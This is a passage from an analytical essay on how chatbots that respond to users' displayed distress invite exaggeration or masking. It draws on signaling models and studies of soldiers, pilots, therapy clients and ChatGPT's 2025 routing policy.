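The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between users. The second is the error from rewarding skill.

| Responsiveness β | Share of variation in natural expression explained by the display | Mean squared error of the replies |
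|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 64% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 5.31 |

If a developer ignores distress, displays are perfectly honest, but every user receives the average reply and the error is 1. If the developer takes displays at face value (β = 1), the error is also 1, even though the display still explains half the variation in natural expression. Half of that error comes from lost information and half from trusting the display too much. A milder response does far better than either, but a developer who then re-estimates the rule from new data will be tempted to strengthen it again.

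Face value does this well only if the developer subtracts the average exaggeration through β₀. A naive developer, who has studied only messages from before the rule existed, would see no exaggeration to subtract. If gaming ability averages 2, the replies will be too soft by 2 units on average, which adds 4 to the error and brings the total to 5. This chatbot would match its users' needs much better if it couldn't detect emotion.

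The results depend heavily on the stakes. For other values of m, the share explained is 1/(1 + m²β²) and the error is (1 − β)² + m²β⁴. If the chatbot takes distress at face value and m is 0.25, the display explains 94% of the variation and the error is 0.06. When m is 3, the display explains 10% and the error is 9. A developer can probably let a chatbot take distress at face value when it affects only the wording of a reply, but not when it could get the user an exception to a rule.

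Users also have more to gain from exaggerating distress when a chatbot stores a note about their mood and consults it in later conversations. A single panicked message can then affect later answers too, which makes it harder to interpret even in the first conversation. Frankel and Kartik describe the same problem in *Muddled Information*, where they show that letting additional observers see a person's action can make it less informative for those who could already see it.

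### Emotion detection in customer service

*When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of model to emotion. In its main setting, customer care, a company uses AI to detect negative emotion and decides how much compensation or attention each customer gets. The company wants to match what it gives to the customer's natural expression, since giving too much wastes money and giving too little may lose the customer. It announces a linear rule and keeps to it, and customers respond by choosing how upset to sound.

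The model adds two complications. The detector makes random errors, unrelated to who the customer is. Displayed anger can also harm the company directly, for instance when other shoppers read a furious review. The company's loss is therefore

loss = (reply − η)² + λx²

where λ (lambda) is the weight of this *spillover effect* compared with the cost of mismatched replies. The company knows the averages and variances of natural expression and gaming ability, and how the two are correlated, but not any individual customer's values. It cannot set β below zero, because that would punish people for expressing emotion.

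Whether the company should use emotion data at all depends on what happens when it raises β slightly from zero. Better matching reduces the loss at a rate of twice the variance of η. But customers start to exaggerate, which increases the spillover at a rate of 2λm times the average of ηγ. The harm from detector errors, and from rewarding good actors, grows only with β² or higher powers of β, so it is negligible for a small first step. Using the data therefore pays when

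λ < variance of η / (m × average of ηγ)

This threshold is exact unless natural expression and gaming ability are positively correlated. If they are, using the data can sometimes be worthwhile at a somewhat higher λ.

In a private conversation, λ is close to zero, and the condition always holds. In the model, a company therefore gains from responding at least a little to detected emotion, however inaccurate the detector is and however much customers game it. Chatbot conversations are mostly private, so a developer who shared this company's aims should not ignore distress altogether. But the result only guarantees that some small β is better than none, so it doesn't justify withholding half of a chatbot's criticism from anyone who sounds sad.

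Higher stakes lower the threshold. If η and γ are unrelated and each has an average of 2 and a variance of 1, the threshold for λ is 0.25 when m is 1 and 0.125 when m is 2. As long as displayed anger does any direct harm, the company does best to ignore emotion completely when the stakes are high enough.

The company should usually respond less than one for one to displayed distress (β below 1), but a β above 1 can be better when the people who naturally express the least distress are the best at faking it. A composed, fluent writer who rarely sounds upset but can do so at will is an example. Suppose one customer has natural expression η = 8 and faking ability γ = 1, and another has η = 2 and γ = 3, with m = 1. When β = 1, they display 9 and 5, so their replies differ by 4 although their natural expressions differ by 6. Raising β to 1.5 makes both exaggerate more and brings their displays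 closer together, to 9.5 and 6.5, but the replies now differ by 4.5, which is closer to the correct difference of 6. A β above 1 is best only if the stakes, the spillover and the detector's errors are all small enough, and the best β never reaches 2. Frankel and Kartik find the same exception in their model, which has no detector errors or spillover.

### Who gains from the rule

A company that corrects for average exaggeration gives the same amount away in total as it would without emotion detection. Compared with a rule that ignores emotion, and leaving aside detector errors, each customer's payoff changes by

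2mβ(η − average η) + m²β²(γ − 2 × average γ)

A customer whose natural expression (η) is average therefore gains only if their gaming ability (γ) is more than twice the average. Suppose m = 1, β = 0.5 and the averages of η and γ are both 2. A customer who is average in both loses 0.5, while one with average η and a γ of 5 gains 0.25. A customer who is naturally more upset than average (η = 3) but has average gaming ability gains 0.5, as the company intended.

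Customers as a group lose, because they all put effort into exaggerating and the average reply stays the same. In *How Can (A)I Help You?*, an article from Texas McCombs, the business school where Yu teaches, Yu calls this a "rat race" of emotional escalation. A company that counts only its own losses ignores the customers' effort, so whenever it uses emotion data, it responds to emotion more strongly than would be best for everyone overall. Yu and colleagues conclude that emotion-driven allocation needs regulation.

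The same gap explains their claim that a better detector can make society worse off. When a detector makes more errors, the company relies on it less, so customers exaggerate less. In an example with no spillover, m = 1, η and γ are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and the average γ is 2. With a perfect detector, the company's best β is about 0.59. Its loss is 0.29 and exaggeration costs the average customer 0.70, for a total of 0.99. If the detector's errors have a variance of 0.5, the best β falls to 0.5. The company's loss rises to 0.44, but the average customer's cost falls to 0.50, so the total falls to 0.94.

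The improvement is small, and it depends on counting a company's misdirected compensation and a customer's effort in the same units. It also depends on the stakes, because when they are low, customers exaggerate little and the more accurate detector is better overall. In this customer-care model, the company always loses from extra errors, so it has no reason to choose a worse detector for its customers' sake. However, Yu and colleagues find that errors may increase profit for a company that uses emotion AI to monitor its own employees.

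They also compare AI with human staff. In the model, human employees perceive a customer's display accurately, but some give an angry customer too much and others too little. Angry customers also wear employees out. AI is therefore the better choice when the stakes are very high or customers are very skilled, mainly because exaggerated anger does not exhaust it.

Chatbot developers would have trouble applying these results precisely. They would need to know how much their users differ in their ability to game the rule and whether that ability is related to distress, and data from before the rule existed would not show either. Also, every customer in the model wants more of the same thing, while some chatbot users want gentle answers and others want figures.

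### Whether people exaggerate to machines

The model assumes that people will exaggerate if they gain from it. Texas McCombs reports that some customers already exaggerate complaints to AI chatbots to get discounts and other benefits, but gives no figures.

*Chatbots in Disguise* reports two laboratory experiments, each with two rounds, on strategic behaviour in complaints to a food delivery platform. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an agent presented as a chatbot, as ChatGPT or as a human, or to one whose identity they did not disclose. Only participants with the undisclosed agent showed significant strategic behaviour. They reported feeling less negative emotion, but what they wrote was more negative. They were also the least satisfied group.

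The mismatch between what people felt and what they wrote is consistent with exaggeration. But the two groups who knew that a machine was handling their complaint did not exaggerate significantly, although they should have exaggerated the most if this knowledge is what leads people to exaggerate. People who don't know what kind of agent they are writing to may exaggerate their anger because it might move a human and has little downside if the agent is a machine, while those who know they are writing to a chatbot may assume that anger won't affect it.

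If that is right, the experiment fits the linear model after all, since users who believe that β is zero have no reason to exaggerate. The experiment varied only whether users knew that the agent was a chatbot. A developer would need to worry mainly about whether users know that the chatbot responds to distress.

Other research suggests that people are more willing to cheat a machine than a person. In *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, Kim, Lee and colleagues attributed this to people expecting to feel less guilt when they deceive a machine. In *No one is watching*, published online in July 2026, Espartel, Rohden and Araújo summarise eight earlier studies in settings such as restaurants, shops, insurance and cash machines, and add four of their own.

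In their pilot study, 94 people in Britain read about Sam, whose airline had lost luggage worth £500. The airline's online system allowed claims of up to £1,500 without proof. On average, participants expected Sam to ask for £726 if they read that a human employee would process the claim, and £807 if they read that an AI agent would. Both groups thought Sam would lie, but the expected overstatement was about a third larger with the AI (£307 rather than £226).

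The next study asked 128 people what they would do themselves if they bought a £1,000 computer with a 10% voucher and received a 30% discount by mistake. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to keep the extra £200 averaged 5.41 among those who imagined dealing with an AI agent and 4.74 among those who imagined dealing with an employee called Alex. The AI group also felt less judged, which statistically accounted for the difference.

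A third study, with 241 people, varied the chance that the company would notice the mistake. Feeling less judged had the strongest effect among people whose self-image depended less on being moral, and when the company was unlikely to find out. In the last study, some of the 196 participants first wrote about a time they had worried about someone's opinion of them. This reminder did not make them feel more judged by the AI. Espartel and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from what people believe an AI agent is capable of, not from a momentary lapse of attention.

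These results are about money and hypothetical choices, and the direct comparisons between AI and human agents in the first three studies only narrowly reach statistical significance. They still bear on two parts of the linear model. If people feel less judged by a chatbot, pretending is easier for them, which amounts to a higher γ. A developer could subtract this increase if it were the same for everybody, but the third study suggests that it is larger for people with weaker scruples. Gaming ability would then vary more, which would make feeling and skill harder to separate. The study also found that the risk of detection can restrain people. This restraint is mostly missing for displayed emotion, because despair has no equivalent of the receipt an airline can demand for a suitcase.

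Cheating on a claim also differs from performing an emotion, because a false sum works as well on a machine as on a person if nobody checks it, while feigned despair works only if the audience responds to it. This could explain why people in these studies were more willing to cheat an AI agent, while people in *Chatbots in Disguise* didn't bother to sound angrier at a chatbot. That difference may disappear as users learn that chatbots do respond to emotion.

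### When gaming reveals something useful

Higher stakes can make a signal more informative. *Stakes and Signals* used a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on schools or as a high-stakes admission exam for the country's top universities. The gap in scores between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with richer students paying for test preparation. But the high-stakes scores were still more informative about how students later did at college.

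This is compatible with the linear model, though it contradicts the simple prediction that gaming always destroys information. Frankel and Kartik assume that the observer cares about η, and they note that their result can reverse if the observer also cares about γ. Preparing for a test may build skills or habits that help at college, or it may be easier for students who already have other advantages there. Either way, a score that mixes ability with preparation can predict success at college better than ability alone.

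γ can represent a user's skill at performing panic, which seems unlikely to reveal anything about their distress. It can also represent how much the user wants the softer reply, because people who want it more will exaggerate more. An exaggerated message would then be poor evidence of fear but fairly good evidence that the user wants gentleness. Knowing this may be more useful than knowing how afraid the user is when a chatbot is choosing a tone, but it is no substitute when the chatbot is deciding whether the user is in danger.

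In Brazil, the scores became more informative, but poorer students fell further behind. A chatbot that rewarded displays of distress would similarly disadvantage people who express themselves drily or struggle to convey emotion in writing, even if its guesses about users were more accurate on average.

### Compensation is scarce and answers are not

The biggest difference between customer service compensation and a chatbot's answers is that compensation is scarce. An airline that pays £807 for £500 of luggage loses £307, and a doctor who spends an hour with someone who exaggerated has an hour less for other patients. But a chatbot that explains a diagnosis gently to one user can do the same for the next.

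This removes much of the reason to penalise exaggeration. In Yu and colleagues' model, giving a calm customer what an upset one gets is a mistake because it wastes the company's money. But giving a calm patient the gentle version of an answer is not a mistake if she prefers it and both versions contain the same facts. An airline could not offer £807 to anyone who asks, but the chatbot can offer the gentle version that way, so nobody has to sound frightened to get it.

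But exaggeration can harm people even when the answer is free. It may first harm the user who exaggerated, who can lose useful criticism or even the answer. The linear model leaves this out because it assumes that each extra unit of displayed distress brings more of what the user wants.

Users who don't exaggerate can lose too, once the developer starts to correct for those who do. With m = 1, β = 0.5 and an average γ of 2, the correction reduces the softness of every reply by 0.5. Users with average gaming ability offset this by exaggerating. A frightened patient who doesn't exaggerate gets a reply 0.5 less soft than if nobody had exaggerated. The same thing happens in the simpler example of 1,000 users. When the chatbot learns to treat panicked messages as 40% likely to be sincere, down from 67%, it responds with less concern to the 160 people who meant them.

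Some of what a chatbot can provide is also scarce. If distress gets a user transferred to a human counsellor, or to a slower model that needs more computing power, each unnecessary transfer uses capacity that someone else may need. In these cases, Yu and colleagues' results apply with little change.

Exceptions to safety rules cost the provider almost nothing, but they can endanger other people. A developer may have a chatbot refuse to say how much of a medicine is lethal, yet want it to tell a terrified parent whose child has just swallowed some. Anyone can type the parent's message, and the chatbot cannot check whether there is a child. Wrongly refusing or wrongly answering could do serious harm. If the exception depends on how terrified the message sounds, it favours people who are good at sounding terrified in writing.

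## Masking: when displayed distress costs the user the full answer

A patient who wants her survival odds has a reason to sound calm if she expects a frightened message to get her a vaguer figure, no figure at all, or a switch to a model she did not choose. She can ask for the five-year survival rate without mentioning that she hasn't slept. Her incentive is the opposite of that of the parent whose child has swallowed a medicine, who has a reason to sound terrified. In the linear model, the sign of the adjustment therefore reverses, and the patient displays η − mβγ instead of η + mβγ.

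Only users who would naturally show some distress can mask it, whereas anyone can add panic to a message, so masking mostly removes the cue from the messages of the people it was supposed to identify. In the example of 1,000 users, suppose half of the 160 distressed users who showed the cue learn that panic keeps them from getting the full answer and start writing flatly. Then 50% of the users who show the cue are distressed, down from 67%. Distressed users now make up 120 of the 840 people who write flatly, or 14%, up from 5%.

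A developer who counted panicked messages would see them fall from 240 to 160 and might conclude that users had become calmer, or even that the gentle answers were helping.

### Why a calm message stops being reassuring

Once the 80 users start masking, the likelihood ratio for a flat message rises from 0.22 to 0.67, so a flat message becomes only weak evidence that its sender is not distressed.

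When calm users' exaggeration brought the number of panicked messages to 400, a chatbot that asked each sender how they were coping would still have reached a distressed person in two out of five conversations. Now 120 distressed users write flatly, and the chatbot would have to ask 840 people to reach them all. Of those 120 users, 80 have just decided not to show how they feel.

Developers can also miss the problem if they check only whether panicked messages are sincere. Some calm users write dramatically, and they have the same reason to tone it down. Suppose 40 of the 80 calm users who showed the cue also start writing flatly. Of the 120 panicked messages that remain, 80 come from distressed users, so the cue is again right 67% of the time and its likelihood ratio is back to 8. But 120 distressed users still write flatly, and they still make up 14% of everyone who does.

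A single policy can cause both masking and exaggeration. The officers interviewed for *Medical and Welfare Officers beliefs about post-deployment screening for mental health disorders* expected some British troops to hide symptoms and others to give misleading answers that would produce false positives. If 80 distressed users mask while 80 calm users exaggerate, the number of panicked messages stays at 240, but only a third now come from distressed users, and the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2.

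### Soldiers who answer with and without their names

Institutions that screen people for distress dealt with masking long before chatbot developers did. US soldiers returning from deployment fill in a health questionnaire that becomes part of their medical record. Some fear that admitting to a mental health problem would hurt their careers, and many have believed it would delay their return home, although such delays were never official Army policy.

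Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* describes a study, published in 2011, in which Christopher Warner and colleagues tested the effect of these fears. They asked 2,500 members of a brigade about to leave Iraq to also answer the routine screening's mental health questions on an anonymous form, and 1,712 did. On the anonymous form, 12.1% met the criteria for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 4.2% on the routine one. If the anonymous rate held for the whole brigade, about 8% of the soldiers who passed the routine screening were hiding symptoms that would have made them fail it.

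The soldiers volunteered for the anonymous survey, so part of the gap could reflect who chose to take part. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) largely avoided this problem in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* They handed out named and anonymous questionnaires alternately to British personnel in Iraq, and 611 of the 612 people they approached took part.

| Who reported what | With name | Anonymously |
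|---|---|---|
| US soldiers: depression or PTSD | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| US soldiers: suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| US soldiers: concern about family conflict | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| British personnel: probable PTSD | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| British personnel: common mental disorders | 18.1% | 22.9% |

The British gap for PTSD is proportionally almost as large as the American gap for depression or PTSD, but it is based on only 5 people in one group and 15 in the other. The gap for common mental disorders could be due to chance. Fear and colleagues suggest that personnel may see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness than other disorders.

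The British study is the closer parallel to a chatbot because little depended on the answers. The researchers promised everyone that commanders would not see individual responses and that nobody would be referred for care. Some people apparently still hid PTSD when they had to give their name. The named group was also less willing to admit why they might hide it. In that group, 34.2% agreed that having a mental health problem would make them seem weak, compared with 46.6% of the anonymous group.

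### Pilots and their medical certificates

Pilots who report certain symptoms can lose their medical certificate, and with it their right to fly. *US flight attendant healthcare avoidance behavior* (Miranda, Hoppes and colleagues, 2026) compared a new anonymous survey of 2,553 flight attendants with an earlier survey of 3,765 US pilots. In these surveys, 56% of the pilots and 66% of the flight attendants reported at least one of four kinds of healthcare avoidance. Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, gives the same 56% figure for a larger group of American and Canadian pilots and attributes it to fear of losing flying status.

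This figure is too broad to measure masking because the four behaviours include flying with a symptom that needed evaluation, and the symptom could be physical. Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study* gives a narrower figure of 26.8% for respondents who had misrepresented or withheld information. It comes from the survey work of William Hoffman, a neurologist who also worked on the flight attendant study. Hoffman's team recruited through social media and Air Force clinics, so the respondents may not be typical of pilots.

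*Mental health of airline pilots in France* reports that 28.3% of 1,220 pilots did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. When the question guaranteed that their careers would not suffer, 54.0% were willing to report them. The second question was hypothetical, and many of the pilots had no symptoms to report, but the answers suggest that many of them worry about the consequences of reporting and not just the embarrassment.

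### Therapy clients and the fear of hospital

In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 psychotherapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which some expected even if they disclosed only mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were less common reasons. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

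All 66 people had already concealed suicidal thoughts, so the 70% does not show how common concealment is. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites two studies by Blanchard and Farber, in which 31% of patients misled their therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once and 21% did so consistently.

Some people hide only part of what they feel. One participant in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts during and after pregnancy, told her therapist about these thoughts but not how close she was to acting on them. Another played down thoughts of self-harm because she believed she was in no danger and that going to hospital would make things worse.

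People also respond to what they believe the rule is. Blanchard and Farber point out that clients may have exaggerated ideas about what leads to hospitalisation. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student held back from a university counsellor partly because they did not know the state's reporting laws. Clinicians interviewed for *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* try to reduce this fear by explaining that suicidal thoughts alone do not necessarily lead to hospital. Explaining a rule can therefore reduce masking if people had imagined something harsher, but it would only confirm fears that were accurate.

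Patients who hide suicidal thoughts can also seem to be doing well. *When the clinician becomes the manager* warns that a patient may stay in treatment, complete a safety plan and appear cooperative while concealing an intention to die. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* used medical records to find people who had reported no suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. The researchers identified 42 eligible patients and interviewed 26, according to Psychiatric News (2018). Some patients may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later, so the records alone cannot show how many were masking.

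Chatbot users have less to gain from hiding distress than therapy clients or pilots do, because a softened answer is a far lighter penalty than hospitalisation or the loss of a licence. But hiding distress is also much easier in a typed message. A therapy client has to control her face and voice while a trained observer asks follow-up questions, whereas a chatbot user can delete a sentence. Rates of concealment among therapy clients and pilots are therefore no guide to how often chatbot users will mask distress, and it is hard to predict whether they will do so less often than therapy clients.

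### Playing down feelings in front of an AI

People also change how they present themselves when they know only that an AI will assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Most of the studies were about applications for jobs, colleges or a research pool. Participants who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a human.

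In one of the experiments, a group described themselves without being assessed, which comes close to measuring natural expression. They averaged 5.42 on a 7-point scale of analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for those facing an AI. The shift from the unassessed group was more than twice as large with the AI. If an employer selected only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would be selected with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

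The cause appears to be a belief that AI values analysis over feeling. In another experiment, 2,370 people ranked eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive. Some first wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition too. They ranked their analytical attributes lower than people who expected a human assessor did, reversing the usual effect.

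The same belief could explain why people in *Chatbots in Disguise* did not bother to sound angrier at a chatbot, and it may lead others to leave emotion out. Once people learn that a chatbot responds to emotion, whether they show more or less of it should depend on which answer they want.

Goergen and colleagues measured how people describe their thinking, not how distressed they sound. Applicants are also trying to impress an assessor, while most chatbot users want help. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more with a chatbot when it seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy in those conversations. Many users evidently open up to chatbots, at least while they see no penalty for it.

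### ChatGPT users after routing began

OpenAI's routing policy created a possible penalty for showing distress in September 2025, and many users objected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a complaint about "silent overrides" of the model a subscriber had chosen. When OpenAI later invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, the thread drew more than 1,200 comments, and most of the replies were sharply critical. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that users blamed the model switches on minor triggers, such as venting about work, and that one accused the company of denying service to people who wanted to "vent/unmask". It also cautions that people who post in that forum are far more engaged than most ChatGPT users.

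For the largest study of the backlash, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from a campaign to keep GPT-4o, an older model known for its warmth. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 7.91% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar changes to how the model behaved. Wu classified the posts only by topic, so these complaints don't show whether users wrote to ChatGPT differently because of routing.

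A few users describe changing how they write. In *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one person credited ChatGPT with helping them survive a very dark period. Around the turn of 2026, they wrote that they had stopped confiding in it and avoided showing any emotion, because emotion set off a scripted response with helpline numbers they had already tried. Another user said they could write robotically but found it unnatural. Fiction writers made a similar complaint in *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, where one said they constantly had to rephrase emotional scenes. These writers were not distressed, so they resemble the calm users in the example who start writing flatly.

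A handful of posts show that masking happens, but not how often. OpenAI could find out by checking its records to see whether individual users wrote less emotionally after September 2025 than before. It would need to compare them with users who had not heard of routing, since people's moods and habits also change for other reasons.

### Who masks first

It seems natural to expect that the first people to mask will be those who most want the truth. A simple calculation supports this only in part. Suppose a chatbot softens its answer whenever displayed distress is above 5, and hiding d units of distress costs a user d²/γ, by analogy with exaggeration. Masking then pays when

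value of the full answer > d²/γ

Two patients might both value the full answer at 4 and have a gaming ability γ of 1. The first has a natural expression of 6 and needs to hide 1 unit, at a cost of 1, so she masks. The second has a natural expression of 9 and would need to hide 4 units, at a cost of 16, so she doesn't mask, even though she values the answer just as much. She would mask only if she valued the answer at more than 16 or had a γ above 4.

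Whether users hide their distress therefore depends on their composure and skill as well as on how much they want the full answer. In this model, mildly distressed users are the first to hide it, and the most distressed still show it unless they are good at hiding it or badly want the full answer.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users adopted a colder, more technical tone to get more critical and genuine replies. Others ignored the flattering parts of an answer or moved to a different chatbot. These users were trying to avoid flattery and politeness, not necessarily to hide distress.

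The forum user who stopped showing emotion had a different aim: keeping a comforting companion. Many others in the campaign for GPT-4o seem to have valued similar things. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, the most common category (36.73%) was trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. When a policy sends distressed users to a model they find colder, people who want comfort also have a reason to mask. More accurately, then, people mask distress when they expect that showing it will lose them something they value, whether that is information or a familiar companion.

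Age may matter too. Goergen and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI assessment depended on traits such as age, personality, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. Only age made a statistically significant difference, and the effect was stronger among younger people. Hoffman's survey found more healthcare avoidance among pilots aged 25 to 40 than among those over 60. Neither result is about chatbots, but both suggest that developers should not assume only experts will adapt.

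If the users who want the full answer do mask first, the policy can look better than it is. Suppose that, of the 160 distressed users who showed the cue, 80 want figures and 80 want a gentle answer without them. At first, half are dissatisfied with the gentle answer. Once the 80 who want figures start hiding their distress, all the distressed users who still show the cue are satisfied. A developer who surveyed them would conclude that distressed people don't want figures, and might then withhold more information.

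### Is it wrong to mask?

A patient who masks her fear can argue that she is doing nothing wrong. The survival rate concerns her own life, and she has given the chatbot every medical fact it needs to estimate the rate. She hasn't lied, since nobody has to mention being afraid when asking a question. If the chatbot would otherwise decide for her that she can't cope with the answer, writing calmly lets her make a choice that was already hers. The risk in learning her prognosis also falls mainly on her, whereas a pilot who hides symptoms puts passengers at risk.

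This is a good defence of the patient, but she gets the figure without the support that she might have received alongside it. A chatbot can't comfort her about a fear she left out of her message. If it gives her a survival rate of 27% in a plain sentence at two in the morning, she may have nobody else to talk to about it.

Many people turn to chatbots because they feel able to be open with them. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 53 people who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. A third had done so because they feared that other people would judge them, and about another third because they had no access to a professional or a friend at the time. Four in five were satisfied with the conversation. The respondents found the survey through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and people who had benefited may have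 been more likely to answer. The survey ended in June 2025, before routing began, so it describes only what users could lose by masking.

People are sometimes more open with software than with humans. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* cites a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some of those thoughts may have passed by then. But if users come to expect a scripted reply whenever they open up, they could become as guarded with chatbots as they are with people. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) reports that some users experience such replies as outright rejection and feel they must "fight with AI to get empathy".

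A patient who masks her fear loses support, but that does not make masking wrong, because the chatbot's policy forces her to choose between facts and comfort. If the chatbot gave her both, she would have no reason to hide her fear. The case for masking is weaker when a user hides an immediate danger to their own life. Ajmani and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o gave a plain factual answer to a question that hinted at suicidal intent without openly expressing distress. A user who has learned to hide distress may get the same kind of answer when they most need someone to notice the danger.

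In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI says it wants its models to look more closely for indirect signals of suicide risk. This could help with users who hide only the obvious signs, although they may learn to hide the subtler ones too. Treating calmness itself as suspicious would be a mistake, because after the 80 distressed users in the example start masking, 720 of the 840 people who write flatly really are calm. If the chatbot softened its answers to those 720 as well, they would have no distress to hide, so they could not get the full answer by writing differently.

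## What can keep an emotional display informative

Masking and exaggeration both start with a user who wants an answer meant for people in a different emotional state. Many signals stay informative even though everyone knows what they lead to. A diner who tells a waiter about a nut allergy, for example, has no reason to lie. An emotional cue could likewise stay informative because users don't want to mislead the chatbot, because misleading it would leave them worse off, or because they can't control what they display. The last two reasons offer little protection for typed messages.

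### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it is free, it binds nobody and nobody can verify it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explained why such messages can still be credible. In their example, Sally applies to a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an easy one. She knows her own ability, but Rayco doesn't. If able people find the easy job dull and less able people find the demanding job overwhelming, Sally tells the truth, because a lie would put her in a job she dislikes. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, Rayco learns nothing from what she says. Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if, and only if, it is true.

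Whether a display of distress passes this test depends on which users want which answer. Suppose a chatbot answers panicked messages gently and without figures, but answers unemotional messages in full. Suppose also that every user knows this and can write either way.

| Distressed users want | Calm users want | What users write | What a panicked message indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gentle answer | The full answer | Distressed users write in a panic, calm users flatly | Distress |
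| The full answer | The full answer | Everyone writes flatly | Nobody sends one |
| The gentle answer | The gentle answer | Everyone writes in a panic | Nothing |
| The full answer | The gentle answer | Distressed users write flatly, calm users in a panic | Calm |

When only distressed users want gentleness, the cue stays reliable even though it is easy to fake, and publishing the rule can make it more accurate. In the example of 1,000 users, 40 distressed people naturally write flatly and 80 calm people naturally write dramatically, so they get the wrong answer until they learn the rule. If half of each group then adjust, 90% of distressed users and 5% of calm ones show the cue, and the likelihood ratio rises from 8 to 18. The cue improves even though 20 distressed people are exaggerating by adding some panic and 40 calm people are masking by toning down their writing.

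The reversed case is plausible. A frightened patient may want every number because not knowing is worse, while a calm one may see no need for them. As long as the chatbot keeps giving figures in reply to flat messages and gentle answers to panicked ones, the cue remains informative, but a flat message now suggests fear. A developer could not use this for long, because if the chatbot started to answer flat messages gently, frightened patients would go back to writing in a panic to get the figures. Farrell and Rabin mention such reversed wishes in a footnote and conclude that, when the listener adapts, talk is no more informative than when all speakers want the same response.

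Real users are a mixture. If they all write whatever gets them the answer they want, the strength of the cue is

likelihood ratio = share of distressed users who want the gentle answer / share of calm users who want it

Suppose 60% of 200 distressed users and 20% of 800 calm ones want the gentle answer, and all who want it send a panicked message. The ratio of the two shares is 3, and 120 of the 280 panicked messages (43%) come from distressed users. If both shares were 40%, the ratio would be 1 and the cue would be no evidence of distress. A developer therefore can't judge whether the cue will last from a survey of how many patients want to avoid figures, unless it reports distressed and calm patients separately.

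Round asking prices in online sales are a signal that has kept its meaning even though anyone can use it. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) analysed millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. A patient seller would rather wait for a better offer, so a round number still indicates a seller who wants a quick sale.

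Farrell and Rabin note that people also seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. Some frightened patients will presumably show their fear even when it means they won't get the figures.

### When users want slightly more than they would get

The user's and developer's interests can also partly agree. A worried user may want a somewhat softer reply than the developer thinks best, but would find it absurd to be addressed like someone in despair. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's reveals only which of several ranges the private information falls into.

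Suppose users' distress is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the developer wants the softness of a reply to equal the user's distress, and every user wants a reply 1 unit softer than that. A scale that shows users' exact distress can't last, because everyone would overstate their distress by 1, and if the chatbot subtracted 1, everyone would overstate it by 2.

Two broad categories can last, however. Users below 3 send a calm message and get a reply of 1.5, the average distress in their group, while users above 3 send a distressed message and get 6.5. A user at 2 would like a reply of 3. She writes calmly because 1.5 is closer to 3 than the 6.5 she would get by exaggerating. Farrell and Rabin note that the only exaggerations available are too large to tempt users.

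The number of categories depends on how much more users want than the developer would give. Three categories can last if the difference is half a unit, but displays carry no information if it is 2.5 units.

A chatbot that distinguishes only between ordinary worry and acute distress may therefore be harder to manipulate than one that adjusts to every small difference in feeling. However, it gives users at 4 and at 9 the same reply. The calculation also assumes that everyone wants the same amount of extra softness and that the developer knows how much. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for real users.

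### Signals that cost more to fake

When interests conflict more sharply, a cost can keep signals honest. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, supplied the standard condition, which is that the signal must be cheaper for people who have the trait than for people who don't. For displays of distress, this becomes

cost to distressed users < value of the gentle answer < cost to calm users

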